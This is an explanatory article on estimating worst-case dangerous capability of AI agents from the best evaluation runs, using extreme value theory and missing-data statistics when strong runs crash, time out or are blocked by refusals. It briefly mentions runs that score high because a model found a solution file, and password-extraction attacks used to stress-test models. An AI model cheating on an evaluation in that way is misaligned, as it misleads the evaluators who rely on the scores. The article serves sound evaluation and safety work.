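# Estimating worst-case AI capability from the best evaluation runs when the strongest runs crash or time out

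## Why estimate worst-case capability from maxima, and what goes wrong when runs fail?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would cause serious harm in the wrong hands, such as breaking into a computer network or helping to make a biological weapon. Companies and government institutes use these tests to decide what precautions a model needs. In a 2024 example protocol, the research organisation METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) described running the model on a suite of tasks, turning the results into a measure of dangerous capability, adjusting that measure for improvements that further work on the model might bring, and comparing it with thresholds for protective measures. An evaluation that underestimates a model can therefore place it below a threshold that it should meet.

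To estimate worst-case capability, evaluators look at a model's highest scores over many attempts, because they care more about how well it can do than how well it usually does. If the strongest attempts tend to be the ones that crash or hit a time limit, the highest recorded score is too low, and this may not be apparent from the remaining scores. Environmental statisticians face the same problem with storm surges when a tide gauge fails during the worst storm and misses the highest water level.

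### Runs, limits and logs

A run is one attempt by a model at one task under fixed settings. In many evaluations the model works as an agent, using tools in a loop. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes the usual set-up. A scaffold of tools, prompts and feedback loops surrounds the language model, and an evaluation harness surrounds both. The harness is the software that hosts the agent's working environment, tracks its calls to the model and handles grading. The agent takes a step, receives the result and takes another, until it decides to stop or hits a limit. The harness then passes the agent's submission to a grader, which may be a set of unit tests, a comparison with a known answer or a second language model acting as judge. The grader returns a score, which is either pass/fail or a number on a scale.

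Limits keep a stuck agent from running forever. In Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an evaluator can cap clock time, spending, messages, model calls or tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* also describes a "working limit", which excludes time spent waiting, for instance after the model's provider rejects a request because of heavy traffic. A clock limit includes that time, so it can end a run for reasons unrelated to the model. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect logs the settings, the input, output and score of each run, any error, and token use.

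### From the average to the maximum

UK AISI tested nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks, giving each model ten attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It reported pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. The newest models reached 55%.

The average over single attempts can be much lower than the maximum, and it is the wrong figure for a user who can keep trying. If a model succeeds in 5% of independent attempts at a task, the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. An attacker who can recognise a success needs only one. METR found that success could vary a good deal between runs with identical agents and prompts, so repetition also matters in practice.

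Even so, practice varies. METR's protocol averaged repeated runs of a task. Inspect also averages them by default, though UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* lists the maximum and pass@k among the alternatives. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment.

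To make the worst case precise, an evaluator can group comparable runs into blocks of n and keep only the highest score in each block, called the block maximum. If the runs are independent and F(x) is the probability that a single run scores x or less, then the block maximum is x or less with probability F(x)ⁿ. For pass-or-fail scores, the block maximum is a pass if any run in the block passes, and its average over tasks is pass@n. The block maximum carries more information when scores are graded. With n = 20, even the median block maximum lies at about the 96.6th percentile of single runs, because 0.966²⁰ is roughly one half.

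Worst-case capability is a high quantile of the block maximum under stated settings and effort. "Worst" means worst for potential victims, so it corresponds to the model's highest scores. A convenient way to express it is the return level, the score that the block maximum exceeds once every r blocks on average. For blocks of 20 runs and r = 10, the return level x satisfies F(x)²⁰ = 0.9, and about one run in 190 exceeds it.

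More attempts raise an estimate based on the best runs, and better tools, a larger token budget or further training may raise it too, so it is not an absolute ceiling. In elicitation guidelines that accompanied its protocol, METR warned that it is hard to put an upper bound on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve. The evaluator therefore has to decide whose effort to imitate. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use methods that minimise under-elicitation (getting less out of a model than it can do) and that match the capabilities of those who might misuse the model.

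Evaluators use block maxima instead of just reading off the top scores because they need to extrapolate. An evaluator with a few hundred runs has few scores in the region of interest and perhaps none beyond it. Under certain conditions, the maxima of large blocks approximately follow the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, a three-parameter family of curves that the evaluator can fit to the observed maxima and extend beyond them.

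A run that scores high because the model found a solution file or made a lucky guess can inflate the maximum, whereas an average would dilute its effect. METR treated a series such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0, 8 on a ten-point task as a possible sign of trouble, and the International Network advises evaluators to scan transcripts for cheating. It makes sense to check the highest surviving scores this way before trying to correct for the missing ones.

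### How a run can end

What a failed run leaves behind depends on how it failed. The table gives Inspect's behaviour under its default settings.

| How the run ends | What the log holds | What enters the block maximum |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finishes and the grader reaches a verdict | A valid score | That score |
| The run hits a limit with nothing the grader can credit | A score of zero, with the token use | Zero |
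| The run hits a limit with creditable partial work | A score for the partial work | A score that may be too low for a full run |
| The run crashes | An error and no score, or no entry at all | Nothing |
| A refusal or safety filter blocks the run | Usually a score of zero, with a refusal marker on the model's output | Zero |

Crashes leave the least data. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, the first run to raise an error stops the whole evaluation by default. If the process itself crashes, for example because it runs out of memory, the log lacks both the runs still in progress and any finished runs that Inspect had not yet written to disk, though a separate buffer keeps their data for three days. Other logs can contain even less. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports 45 incomplete attempts whose records contain an unanswered request to the model and no exit status or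 reason.

Refusals can produce misleading scores. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that when a provider's safety filter blocks a run, the run typically still goes on to grading and scores zero, exactly like a genuine failure. The evaluator can tell Inspect to raise an error instead, so that the score is visibly missing rather than falsely zero. For some models, the evaluator can also have a second model answer the declined request. The run may then finish, but its score partly reflects the second model's work.

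A lost run is one that the evaluator started but that returned no valid final score; a surviving run returned one. Crashed runs are lost. Whether a run that scored zero on reaching a limit is also lost depends on the evaluation's stated settings. If the question is what the model can do with 2.5 million tokens, running out of tokens is a valid result. But if the question is about a realistic attacker who could use ten times as many tokens, the evaluator has seen only the start of the run, and the zero is not a valid score.

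Published evaluations differ in how they treat runs that end early. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) treats an exhausted budget as an observed failure. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), a study of agents that attack test networks, excludes crashes, refusals and runs that exhausted a budget while still making progress. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) filters out infrastructure failures but grades timed-out runs on the state they left, and NVIDIA's evaluation software also checks partial work after a timeout. *SpatialBench* (2025), a biology benchmark, counts a crash as a failure and describes this as conservative because it penalises models that crash. That description is fair for a benchmark that ranks products, but in an assessment of danger the same rule errs towards making models look safe. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) found 79 evaluations that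 merge running out of budget with failure, which prevents readers from reclassifying the runs themselves.

Summary figures can also hide missing scores. Inspect's built-in ways of combining attempts leave out unscored ones, as UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* notes. Inspect's "max" is therefore the observed maximum, the highest score among the scored runs, rather than the true maximum over all n runs. Averages can mislead in a similar way. In an example from UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, a task with one correct attempt and one unscored attempt averages to 1.0 and the summary reports no unscored tasks, so the missing score is visible only in the records of the individual attempts.

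### What one lost run does to a block

In an invented block of five runs, the scores are 31, 38, 44, 52 and 85 out of 100, so the mean is 50 and the maximum is 85. If the run that would have scored 85 crashes before grading, the mean of the other four is 41.25, a fall of 8.75 points, while the maximum falls 33 points to 52. Scoring the crashed run as zero lowers the mean to 33 and leaves the maximum at 52.

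Losing the best of n runs in a block lowers the mean by 1/n of the gap between the best score and the average of the rest, so this effect shrinks as blocks grow. The loss lowers the maximum by the full gap between the best and second-best scores.

Crashes can bias the maximum even when they are no more likely to hit strong runs than weak ones. Suppose a crash removes one of the five runs at random. The mean of the surviving runs is still 50 on average, but the observed maximum is 85 in four of the five cases and 52 in the other, which averages 78.4. This bias is much smaller than the bias from losing the best run every time, so it matters whether runs are missing at random.

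One cautious response is to report bounds. If runs remain unscorable after a rerun, *AGIBenchmark* provides for counting them first as failures and then as successes. In the invented block, scoring the lost run as 0 and then as 100 gives a range of 33 to 53 for the mean and 52 to 100 for the maximum.

### Spurious and real bottlenecks

METR's elicitation guidelines were an early method for deciding which failures to correct. The goal was a score that reflected what a model could do with a plausible amount of further work on its training, prompts and tools. Spurious bottlenecks are failures that an evaluator can fix easily and that do not reflect underlying ability, such as a crash, a wrongly set token or time limit that stops the run early, or a refusal on ethical grounds. Real bottlenecks have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. METR also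 defined "tradeoffs", where a fix for one task may cause trouble on another. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it exhausts its token budget.

The guidelines required real failures on the final test to be counted as failures. For spurious ones, they allowed the evaluator to fix the fault and rerun the task, patch the fault and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. Each option is a rough correction for lost runs. Counting a run as a success guards against underestimation but may credit the model with something it could not do, and if the task is graded on a scale, someone has to choose the score. A rerun replaces the lost score with one from a new attempt, which may be worse than the attempt that crashed. *Handling Errors* warns that retries can also raise results, because if certain inputs trigger the error, those inputs get more chances to succeed.

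METR wrote that researchers should not use their discretion over exclusions and reruns to lower the total score, and it treated a significant drop in the score after exclusions and reruns as evidence of gaming. It also called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", because it had not tested whether the categories were natural.

The distinction is still used, partly under other names. UK AISI borrowed the term "spurious failure" in its study of the 71 cybersecurity tasks. One model refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts, and the institute concluded that it could not tell whether the model was able to solve those tasks. *Scoring Policy* separates verdicts on the model from failures of the infrastructure or the grader. METR counted refusals as spurious, but Inspect by default scores them like any other output. The International Network's 2026 guidance advises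 evaluators to read the transcripts of failed runs, categorise the failures and consider whether to rerun the affected parts. It leaves problems specific to agents to other documents and gives no procedure for estimating a maximum when some runs are missing.

### Research on the question

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have applied missing-data methods for block maxima to AI evaluation logs, judging from searches of the preprint literature. The nearest work on AI uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and rare events, to forecast how a maximum grows with the number of queries or tasks, rather than to estimate what it would have been had every run finished. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) forecasts how the risk of a rare behaviour grows when a model in use receives far more queries than its evaluators tried. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language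 Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability that the worst of many unseen queries exceeds a given level of risk. Its estimates from 30% of 7,725 queries gave a reliable approximation for the other 70%. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fits a line to the top scores from a small set of tasks and extends it to rarer ones.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) uses capture-recapture, a technique that ecologists developed to count animals from overlapping samples, to estimate how many actions are missing from incomplete agent logs. It does not estimate the high score that may be lost when a run fails.

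Even in environmental statistics, little has been written about missing data in extreme value analysis. *Accounting for missing data when modelling block maxima* (2025) cites Healy and colleagues, who complain that extreme value analysis generally neglects the problem. It also cites a follow-up in which Richards and colleagues found that, for one class of models of spatial extremes, the effect of missing data on the results can depend on why the data are missing.

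## When does extreme value theory apply to evaluation scores?

A block maximum is x or less with probability F(x)ⁿ, where F is the distribution of single scores. An evaluator who knew F would need no further theory, but in practice the evaluator has to estimate F from the runs, and raising the estimate to a high power magnifies small errors near the top. If the true F(x) is 0.995 and the estimate is 0.990, the estimated chance that the best of 100 runs exceeds x is 63% instead of 39%. Extreme value theory avoids this step by modeling the maxima directly, but it works only for scores that meet certain conditions, which some common evaluation scores do not.

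### The extremal types theorem

The extremal types theorem does for maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. Let M be the highest of n independent scores from the same distribution. M tends to rise as n grows, so the theorem concerns (M − a)/b, where a and b > 0 depend on n and offset the changes in M's level and spread. If the distribution of (M − a)/b approaches a limit as n grows, and that limit does not put all its probability on a single value, the limit must be a GEV distribution. The theorem does not guarantee that such a limit exists.

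Real blocks are finite. As *Accounting for missing data when modelling block maxima* explains, statisticians therefore treat the limit as an approximation for one large, fixed n, and a and b disappear into the parameters of the fitted curve. The probability that a block maximum is z or less is then approximately

G(z) = exp{−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)} if ξ ≠ 0, and

G(z) = exp{−exp[−(z − μ)/σ]} if ξ = 0,

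with the square bracket in the first line set to zero wherever it would be negative.

The location μ sets the general level of the maxima, and about 37% of them fall at or below it. The scale σ, which is always positive, sets how widely they spread. The shape ξ controls what happens beyond the highest observed score:

- If ξ is negative, the distribution has a finite upper end at μ − σ/ξ. Scores spread evenly between 0 and 100 give ξ = −1.
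- If ξ is zero, there is no upper end, but the chance of exceeding a high level falls off exponentially. Normal and exponential scores give this light tail.
- If ξ is positive, the chance falls off only as a power of the level. This is a heavy tail, in which the next record can far exceed the last.

Older texts treat the three cases as separate distributions called Weibull, Gumbel and Fréchet. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) writes them out in that form.

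### Return levels

A block maximum exceeds the r-block return level with probability 1/r, so solving G(z) = 1 − 1/r gives

z = μ + (σ/ξ){[−log(1 − 1/r)]^(−ξ) − 1} if ξ ≠ 0, and

z = μ − σ log[−log(1 − 1/r)] if ξ = 0.

In an invented example, a task is scored from 0 to 100 and the fit has location 60 and scale 8. The table gives the return levels for three values of the shape parameter.

| Shape | 10 blocks | 100 blocks | 1,000 blocks |
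|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 74.5 | 84.1 | 90.0 |
| 0 | 78.0 | 96.8 | 115.3 |
| 0.2 | 82.7 | 120.4 | 179.2 |

The three answers lie within about eight points of each other at ten blocks but differ by 36 points at a hundred, where one of them is impossible on this scale. An evaluator with thirty or forty block maxima has some evidence about the ten-block level but has to extrapolate to the hundred-block level, where the answer depends mostly on the shape.

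The shape is also the hardest parameter to estimate. *Accounting for missing data when modelling block maxima* simulates 50 blocks of 365 draws from an exponential distribution, whose true shape is zero. The fit gave a location of 5.87, a scale of 0.83 and a shape of 0.15. Putting these into the formula gives return levels of 8.1, 11.4 and 15.9 for 10, 100 and 1,000 blocks. The exact values for the exponential distribution are 8.2, 10.5 and 12.8. So even with complete, well-behaved data, a fit can be very accurate within the range of the observed maxima but three units too high far beyond it.

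### What the conditions require of runs

The theorem assumes independent scores. Runs from separate sessions of the same model are nearly independent if each starts in a fresh environment. They are much less independent if they share a memory file, a cached plan or a sandbox that an earlier run has altered, and twenty such runs may explore no more than five independent ones would.

The runs must also use the same model version, tools, prompts and limits, or the maxima of different blocks will not follow one distribution. Lost runs cause the same problem because they leave blocks of unequal size.

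The required block size depends on the distribution of single scores, which the evaluator does not know. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025), a paper on choosing the best of several model outputs, drew n values from a normal distribution, kept the maximum, and repeated this 10,000 times. It found good agreement with the Gumbel limit from n = 32. The agreement holds for the bulk of the maxima but not far into the tail. For blocks of 32 normal scores, the usual Gumbel approximation puts the hundred-block return level 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, while the exact value is 3.4. A fit with a free shape parameter would remove part of this error by making the shape slightly negative, which is one reason to estimate the shape even when theory suggests it is zero.

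Finally, the score needs many possible values, especially near the top. This condition rules out the most common kind of evaluation score.

### Why pass-or-fail scores have no tail

If a pass scores 1, a fail scores 0 and each run passes with probability p, the maximum of n runs is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ and 0 otherwise. With p = 0.02 and n = 25, that probability is 0.40, so about twenty out of fifty blocks of 25 runs would have a maximum of 1. With n = 250, the probability is 0.994. As n grows further, the maximum is almost always 1, which is the single-value limit that the theorem excludes.

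When each run scores either 0 (fail) or 1 (pass), there is no score above 1 for a fitted curve to extend to. The only unknown is p, the probability that a run passes, which the evaluator can estimate directly from the share of runs that pass. Fitting a three-parameter generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution to the zeros and ones would add no information.

An evaluator may still want to extrapolate to more attempts, for example from pass@10 to pass@1,000. For a single task, this requires only p, the probability that one attempt succeeds. For a suite of tasks, it requires the distribution of p across tasks, including the hard tasks with very small p, which determine how pass@k grows when k is large. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one approach, which is to fit a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) to the observed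 success rates and average 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over the fitted curve.

A few attempts per task reveal little about very small values of p. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, treat the tasks as a random sample and prove that counts of successes in n attempts per task determine pass@k only up to k = n, except in special cases. For larger k, different distributions of p can produce exactly the same counts but different forecasts. In one of their examples, two distributions match exactly at 64 attempts per task, so adding more tasks with 64 attempts each would never distinguish them. Yet as k grows, the share of unsolved tasks eventually falls exponentially under one distribution and only as 1/(k + 1) under the other.

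One analysis used public data with 10,000 attempts per problem to test how precisely 16 attempts per problem could determine the failure rate at 1,000 attempts, even with unlimited problems. On problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, the highest and lowest failure rates compatible with the counts differed by a factor of 183 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 2,612 for the 70-billion-parameter version. With 64 attempts per problem, the range shrank to about 3%. A forecast using the beta approach also understated the remaining failures on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by a factor of at least 85.

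Singh and Singh also show that if a share q of tasks is still unsolved after n attempts each, the expected share unsolved after k attempts lies between q^(k/n) and q. In the UK AISI cybersecurity tests, the newest models solved 55% of tasks within ten attempts, so q is 0.45. Ignoring sampling error, their pass@100 could be anywhere from 55% to 99.97%. The full counts would narrow this range, but its width shows how much a forecast from ten attempts relies on assumptions about the hard tasks.

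### Steps, ceilings and ties

Graded scores provide more information for extreme value theory than pass/fail scores do, although they have their own problems. An evaluation can score a multi-step cyberattack by the number of steps completed, and a programming task by the share of tests passed or the speed of the resulting code.

Ties are often harmless. Rounding scores and then taking the maximum gives the same result as taking the maximum and then rounding it, so a coarse scale adds an error of roughly one rounding unit. Suppose that an agent completes each further step of a long task with probability 0.9. Strictly, the maxima have no GEV limit, because ties for the top score do not become rare as the blocks grow. But the number of steps is an exponential score rounded down, and the maxima of the unrounded score have a scale of about 9.5 steps, so an error of one step matters little. With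 a probability of 0.5 per step, the scale is only 1.4 steps, and the same error is serious. Some graders are coarser still. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses a judge model that returns one of five values, and reduces these to harmful or not harmful.

Steps can also differ greatly in difficulty. If most runs stall at step nine because step ten needs an unusual exploit, the scores up to nine contain little information about how far a run would go after completing step ten. Extrapolating from a curve fitted to those scores means assuming that progress beyond step nine follows the earlier pattern.

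A maximum possible score creates a different problem. On a scale from 0 to 100, the true shape parameter cannot be positive, but an estimate of it can be. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how this happens. Zhou ran four open-weight language models on 30,000 prompts each and scored the replies with a classifier that returns a probability of toxicity. Instead of block maxima, Zhou used peaks over threshold, which estimates the same shape parameter from every score above a high threshold. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, the estimates were between 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean extremely heavy tails, although no score can exceed 1. Most replies scored close to 0 and a few close to 1, so the tail looked heavy until it reached the maximum. With the threshold at the 99th percentile, many of the remaining scores were crowded just below 1, and one model's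 estimate switched to −1.01.

Zhou then replaced each score s with its logit, log(s/(1 − s)), which stretches the ends of the scale. At the 99th percentile, the estimated shapes were between −0.18 and 0, and a goodness-of-fit test did not reject the fit for any of the four models. On the original scale, at the 95th percentile, it had rejected three. The logit of a perfect score is infinite, so the transformation helps with scores that cluster just below the maximum but not with runs that reach it. An unbounded score doesn't guarantee a good fit either. When Zhou rescored the same replies by how improbable they were under a second model, the test rejected the fit every time.

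If many runs get a perfect score, the task is saturated. When more than one block in ten contains a perfect score, the ten-block return level is the perfect score. The evaluator can report how often runs reach that score, but needs a harder task to measure capability beyond it.

Zhou's results also give an idea of how much data a shape estimate needs. The estimate's standard error is approximately (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of scores above the threshold. With 50 such scores and a light tail (ξ = 0), the standard error is 0.14. Fifty scores could therefore hardly distinguish a shape of 0 from a shape of 0.2, a difference that raised the hundred-block return level by 24 points in the invented example above. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, 100 of which scored above the threshold, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to raise the shape by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference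 was 0.009. Every condition of the pilot had passed the goodness-of-fit test, so passing it is weak evidence that the estimated shape is right.

### Mixtures of tasks and strategies

Evaluators often pool runs from many tasks to get enough data. If each block holds runs of only one task, the maxima from easy and hard tasks follow different distributions, and a single GEV curve fitted to all of them won't describe any task. Sea levels also vary by season, so environmental statisticians usually take the maximum of a whole year, which puts every season in every block. Evaluators can likewise build each block from the same set of tasks, with the same number of runs of each. The maxima are then comparable, but most will come from the easiest tasks, and the result describes the suite rather than any task in it. Estimating the worst case for a particular dangerous task requires many runs of that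 task.

Mixtures also occur within a single task. Suppose that in 499 runs out of 500 an agent attacks a server by guessing passwords and completes only a few steps, while in the remaining run it finds a software flaw and completes the attack. There is about a 67% chance that the rare strategy will not appear in a sample of 200 runs. If it doesn't, the maxima of those runs may follow a GEV distribution closely and give a stable shape estimate, but the extrapolation will still be far too low because it extends the tail of the password-guessing runs.

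*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* studies this failure for forecasts based on the highest risk scores. In one experiment, language models had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a sample of 44 prompts usually contained none and a sample of 891 usually contained at least one. When the small sample contained none, the forecast reflected only the ordinary attacks. The paper's formula for the forecast error has a separate term for this case, which always pushes the forecast towards underestimation. No test on the observed scores can rule out that a sample has missed a rare strategy, so an evaluator can only look for such strategies by other means, such as reading the transcripts of the best runs or asking experts how they would attack the task.

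### More blocks or larger blocks

Larger blocks reduce systematic error because their maxima follow a GEV distribution more closely, but with a fixed number of runs they also yield fewer maxima, which increases random error in the fitted parameters. From 600 runs, an evaluator can form 60 blocks of 10 or 10 blocks of 60. Blocks of 10 may be too small for the GEV approximation, and 10 maxima are too few to fit three parameters precisely, so something like 30 blocks of 20 is a plausible compromise.

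Environmental data usually come with a natural block, the year, and records of 30 to 50 years are common. Evaluation runs have no natural order, so the evaluator can choose the block size but must make sure the choice does not change which score is being estimated. A score that one run in 1,000 exceeds is roughly the 100-block return level for blocks of 10 runs, but the 17-block level for blocks of 60. Setting the target in runs and then converting it to blocks keeps the results comparable.

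The evaluator can also check the block size by comparing the shapes estimated from different sizes. The larger of two independent maxima from the same GEV distribution follows a GEV distribution with the same shape, so if blocks of 10 are large enough, blocks of 20 and 40 should give similar shapes, apart from noise. Zhou used the equivalent check for thresholds. At one of the five thresholds he tried, two models appeared to have different tails, but the shape for one of them changed too much at neighbouring thresholds for the result to count. The evaluator should choose the block size before seeing the return levels, to avoid picking the size that gives the more comfortable answer. Shuffling the runs into new blocks and averaging the estimates makes the result less dependent on one particular grouping, but it adds no information about scores above the highest observed.

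Statisticians often criticise block maxima for wasting data, because a block's second-best score goes unused even if it exceeds another block's best. But *Accounting for missing data when modelling block maxima* cites Bücher and Zhou, who found cases where block maxima are preferable to peaks over threshold. For evaluators, the main attraction of block maxima is that they directly address the practical question of how well the best of n attempts will do.

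### Forecasting rare behaviours from elicitation probabilities

The best-known use of extreme value theory on language models is *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (February 2025). It models the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance that the model's reply shows a specified behaviour. It aims to forecast the highest elicitation probability among the many more queries a model will receive in use.

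The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out very small probabilities. It then takes the ten highest scores from the test and plots each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. If the scores have a light tail, these points lie close to a straight line, and extending the line gives a forecast for rarer queries. This assumes that the shape is zero. The paper argues for the assumption by analogy with the scaling laws that describe how models improve with training, and leaves testing the other two types to future work.

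To test the forecasts, they generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and measured elicitation probabilities for four models. In most experiments they used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate without generating text. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

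The tail method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, against 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries. If both figures for the tail method describe the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Larger samples helped the tail method considerably and the log-normal method hardly at all. The tail method also underestimated the risk less often, in 34% of cases against 72%, which matters because underestimates are the dangerous errors here.

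In a smaller test, whole replies were sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a keyword that signalled useful instructions. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.17 on average and correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether it would exceed one half. The paper does not test what happens when the queries in use differ in kind from those in the test.

Later results were less favourable. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* applied the same method to real user prompts that a dataset marked as toxic, and measured risk as the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The paper also works out which tails break the straight line. The forecast tends to be too high when the tail is lighter than exponential and too low when it is heavier. For normal and log-normal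 scores, this error gradually becomes unimportant as the sample grows, but for heavy tails and for scores with a ceiling, a comparable error remains at any sample size.

### Measuring rare behaviours without extrapolation

Two papers from 2026 estimate tail probabilities without relying on the GEV limit. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* estimates the chance that a given query gets a harmful reply. Because harmful replies can be very rare, the method alters the model's internal activations to make such replies more common, samples from the altered model, and reweights the replies to recover the original probabilities. Its estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to only 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when it always chose the likeliest next word, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 samples.

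The paper's forecast of the probability that the worst of n unseen queries has a risk above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ, where F(τ) is the share of tested queries with a risk of at most τ. This is the same formula as for a block maximum, with the observed distribution in place of a fitted tail. It avoids any assumption about the distribution's shape, but it gives zero probability to a risk higher than any in the test. Its success in predicting unseen queries also calls for some caution, because the 7,725 queries consisted of 25 rewrites each of 309 originals. If the queries were split at random rewrite by rewrite, as the paper's description suggests, nearly every "unseen" query had other rewrites of the same original in the test set.

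*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates how often a model's reply reaches 20,000 tokens or consists almost entirely of repetition. The prompts are strings of tokens drawn from an artificial distribution built from a small language model's vocabulary. The method starts with 1,000 random prompts, keeps the 10% with the most extreme replies, generates variations of those, and repeats until enough replies cross the threshold. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by one tenth, so four rounds can reach events with a probability of a few in ten thousand. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the paper estimates a 0.03% probability of a reply reaching 20,000 tokens, using 3,700 evaluations.

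Eshra and colleagues compared the method with ordinary random sampling in four configurations. In all four, the average estimate fell within the 95% confidence interval from the random samples. They don't claim that the method is accurate for much rarer events, and they warn that ties can bias the estimates. For open-weight models, they cut replies off three tokens above the threshold, so the longest replies are nearly identical in length and their lengths would be useless for fitting a tail. Building the prompts from a different small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of a hundred.

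### Why a tail over queries is not a tail over runs

In all of this work, the tail describes how likely a model is to do something. In the forecasting paper, queries vary and each has a fixed probability of eliciting the behaviour. In a capability evaluation, the tail instead describes how well the model does. The task and settings are fixed, and scores vary because of chance in the model's own choices and its environment. A query with an elicitation probability of 0.9 works about nine times in ten, but a run that scores 90 out of 100 may be a success that the model cannot repeat in another thousand attempts.

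The scores also differ, because an elicitation probability is a continuous number that can be calculated precisely even when it is one in a billion. Even if every attack in a test fails, we can therefore see how close each one came. A failed agent run usually produces a zero or a count of steps. For pass-or-fail tasks, the closest equivalent to an elicitation probability is the success rate p, and estimating a small p takes many runs.

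The largest practical difference may be the time each sample takes. The forecasting methods could draw on thousands of queries that each took a fraction of a second, with up to 90,000 more available to check the forecasts. An agent run may take hours, and evaluators rarely have more than a few hundred runs of one task. The success of straight-line forecasts for elicitation probabilities is therefore little evidence that GEV fits will work for agent scores. Evaluators could test this on a task that an agent finishes in minutes. They could run it several thousand times, fit the maxima from the first few hundred runs, and compare the return levels with the scores of the rest.

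## When are lost runs missing at random, and when are they not?

A GEV distribution describes worst-case capability only if it is fitted to the true maxima. When runs crash or time out, the evaluator has only the observed maxima, and the correction depends on why the runs were lost. Statisticians sort the causes into three types, using a framework that Rubin introduced in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) and later developed with Roderick Little.

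### The three types of missing data

Let Y be the score that a run would have had if nothing had interrupted it. Let R be 1 if the run returned a valid score and 0 if it is a lost run. Let X stand for everything else that the log records about the run, such as its task, start time, machine and memory use. The types differ in what the probability of loss depends on:

- Missing completely at random (MCAR): P(R = 0 | Y, X) = P(R = 0). Every run has the same chance of loss.
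- Missing at random (MAR): P(R = 0 | Y, X) = P(R = 0 | X). The chance of loss may vary with the record, but among runs with the same record it does not vary with the score.
- Missing not at random (MNAR): P(R = 0 | Y, X) still varies with Y among runs with the same record.

Enders (2022) points out in *Applied Missing Data Analysis* that the name "missing at random" (MAR) is misleading, because it describes a systematic process. Nearly all the losses could fall on one kind of run and still be MAR. An equivalent definition is that lost and surviving runs with the same record have the same distribution of scores, or f(y | x, R = 0) = f(y | x, R = 1). Surviving runs can therefore stand in for lost runs with the same record.

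*Estimating Extreme Wave Surges in the Presence of Missing Data* (McVittie and Murphy, 2025) gives an example of each type for buoys that measure waves. If a buoy fails at moments unrelated to the waves, the data are MCAR. If it fails more often as it wears out, the data are MAR, because the date of each reading is known. If high waves break it, the data are MNAR. McVittie and Murphy consider MAR and MNAR more common in real data than MCAR. In their MNAR scenario, a known number of the highest readings in a block are missing, so the true maximum is among them. Evaluators rarely know this much, since a crashed run could have been the best or the worst in its block.

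Authors use the term MCAR differently. *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) reports that Rubin's 1976 paper did not mention MCAR, and that some later authors use the term even when the chance of loss depends on recorded covariates. An evaluator who reads that a method "requires MCAR" should check which meaning the author intends.

### When the cause of loss can be ignored

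Rubin's main result concerns when an analyst can estimate the distribution of Y without modelling the losses. Suppose the distribution of scores given the record is f(y | x; θ), with unknown parameters θ. The likelihood, which measures how well a value of θ explains the data, is a product with one factor for each run. A surviving run with score y contributes

f(y | x; θ) · P(R = 1 | x, y),

and a lost run, whose score could have been anything, contributes

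∫ f(y | x; θ) · P(R = 0 | x, y) dy.

Under MAR, the probability of loss does not depend on y, so it moves outside the integral. The remaining integral equals 1, and the lost run contributes only P(R = 0 | x), which does not depend on θ. The evaluator can then estimate θ from only the surviving runs, provided that θ and the parameters of the loss process are unrelated. Under MNAR, the probability stays inside the integral, and the estimate of θ depends on how the chance of loss varies with the unobserved scores.

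Statisticians call losses "ignorable" when they meet Rubin's conditions, but the term applies to the distribution of single scores given the record. Even random losses lower the observed maximum on average, so the maximum can be too low even when the losses are ignorable.

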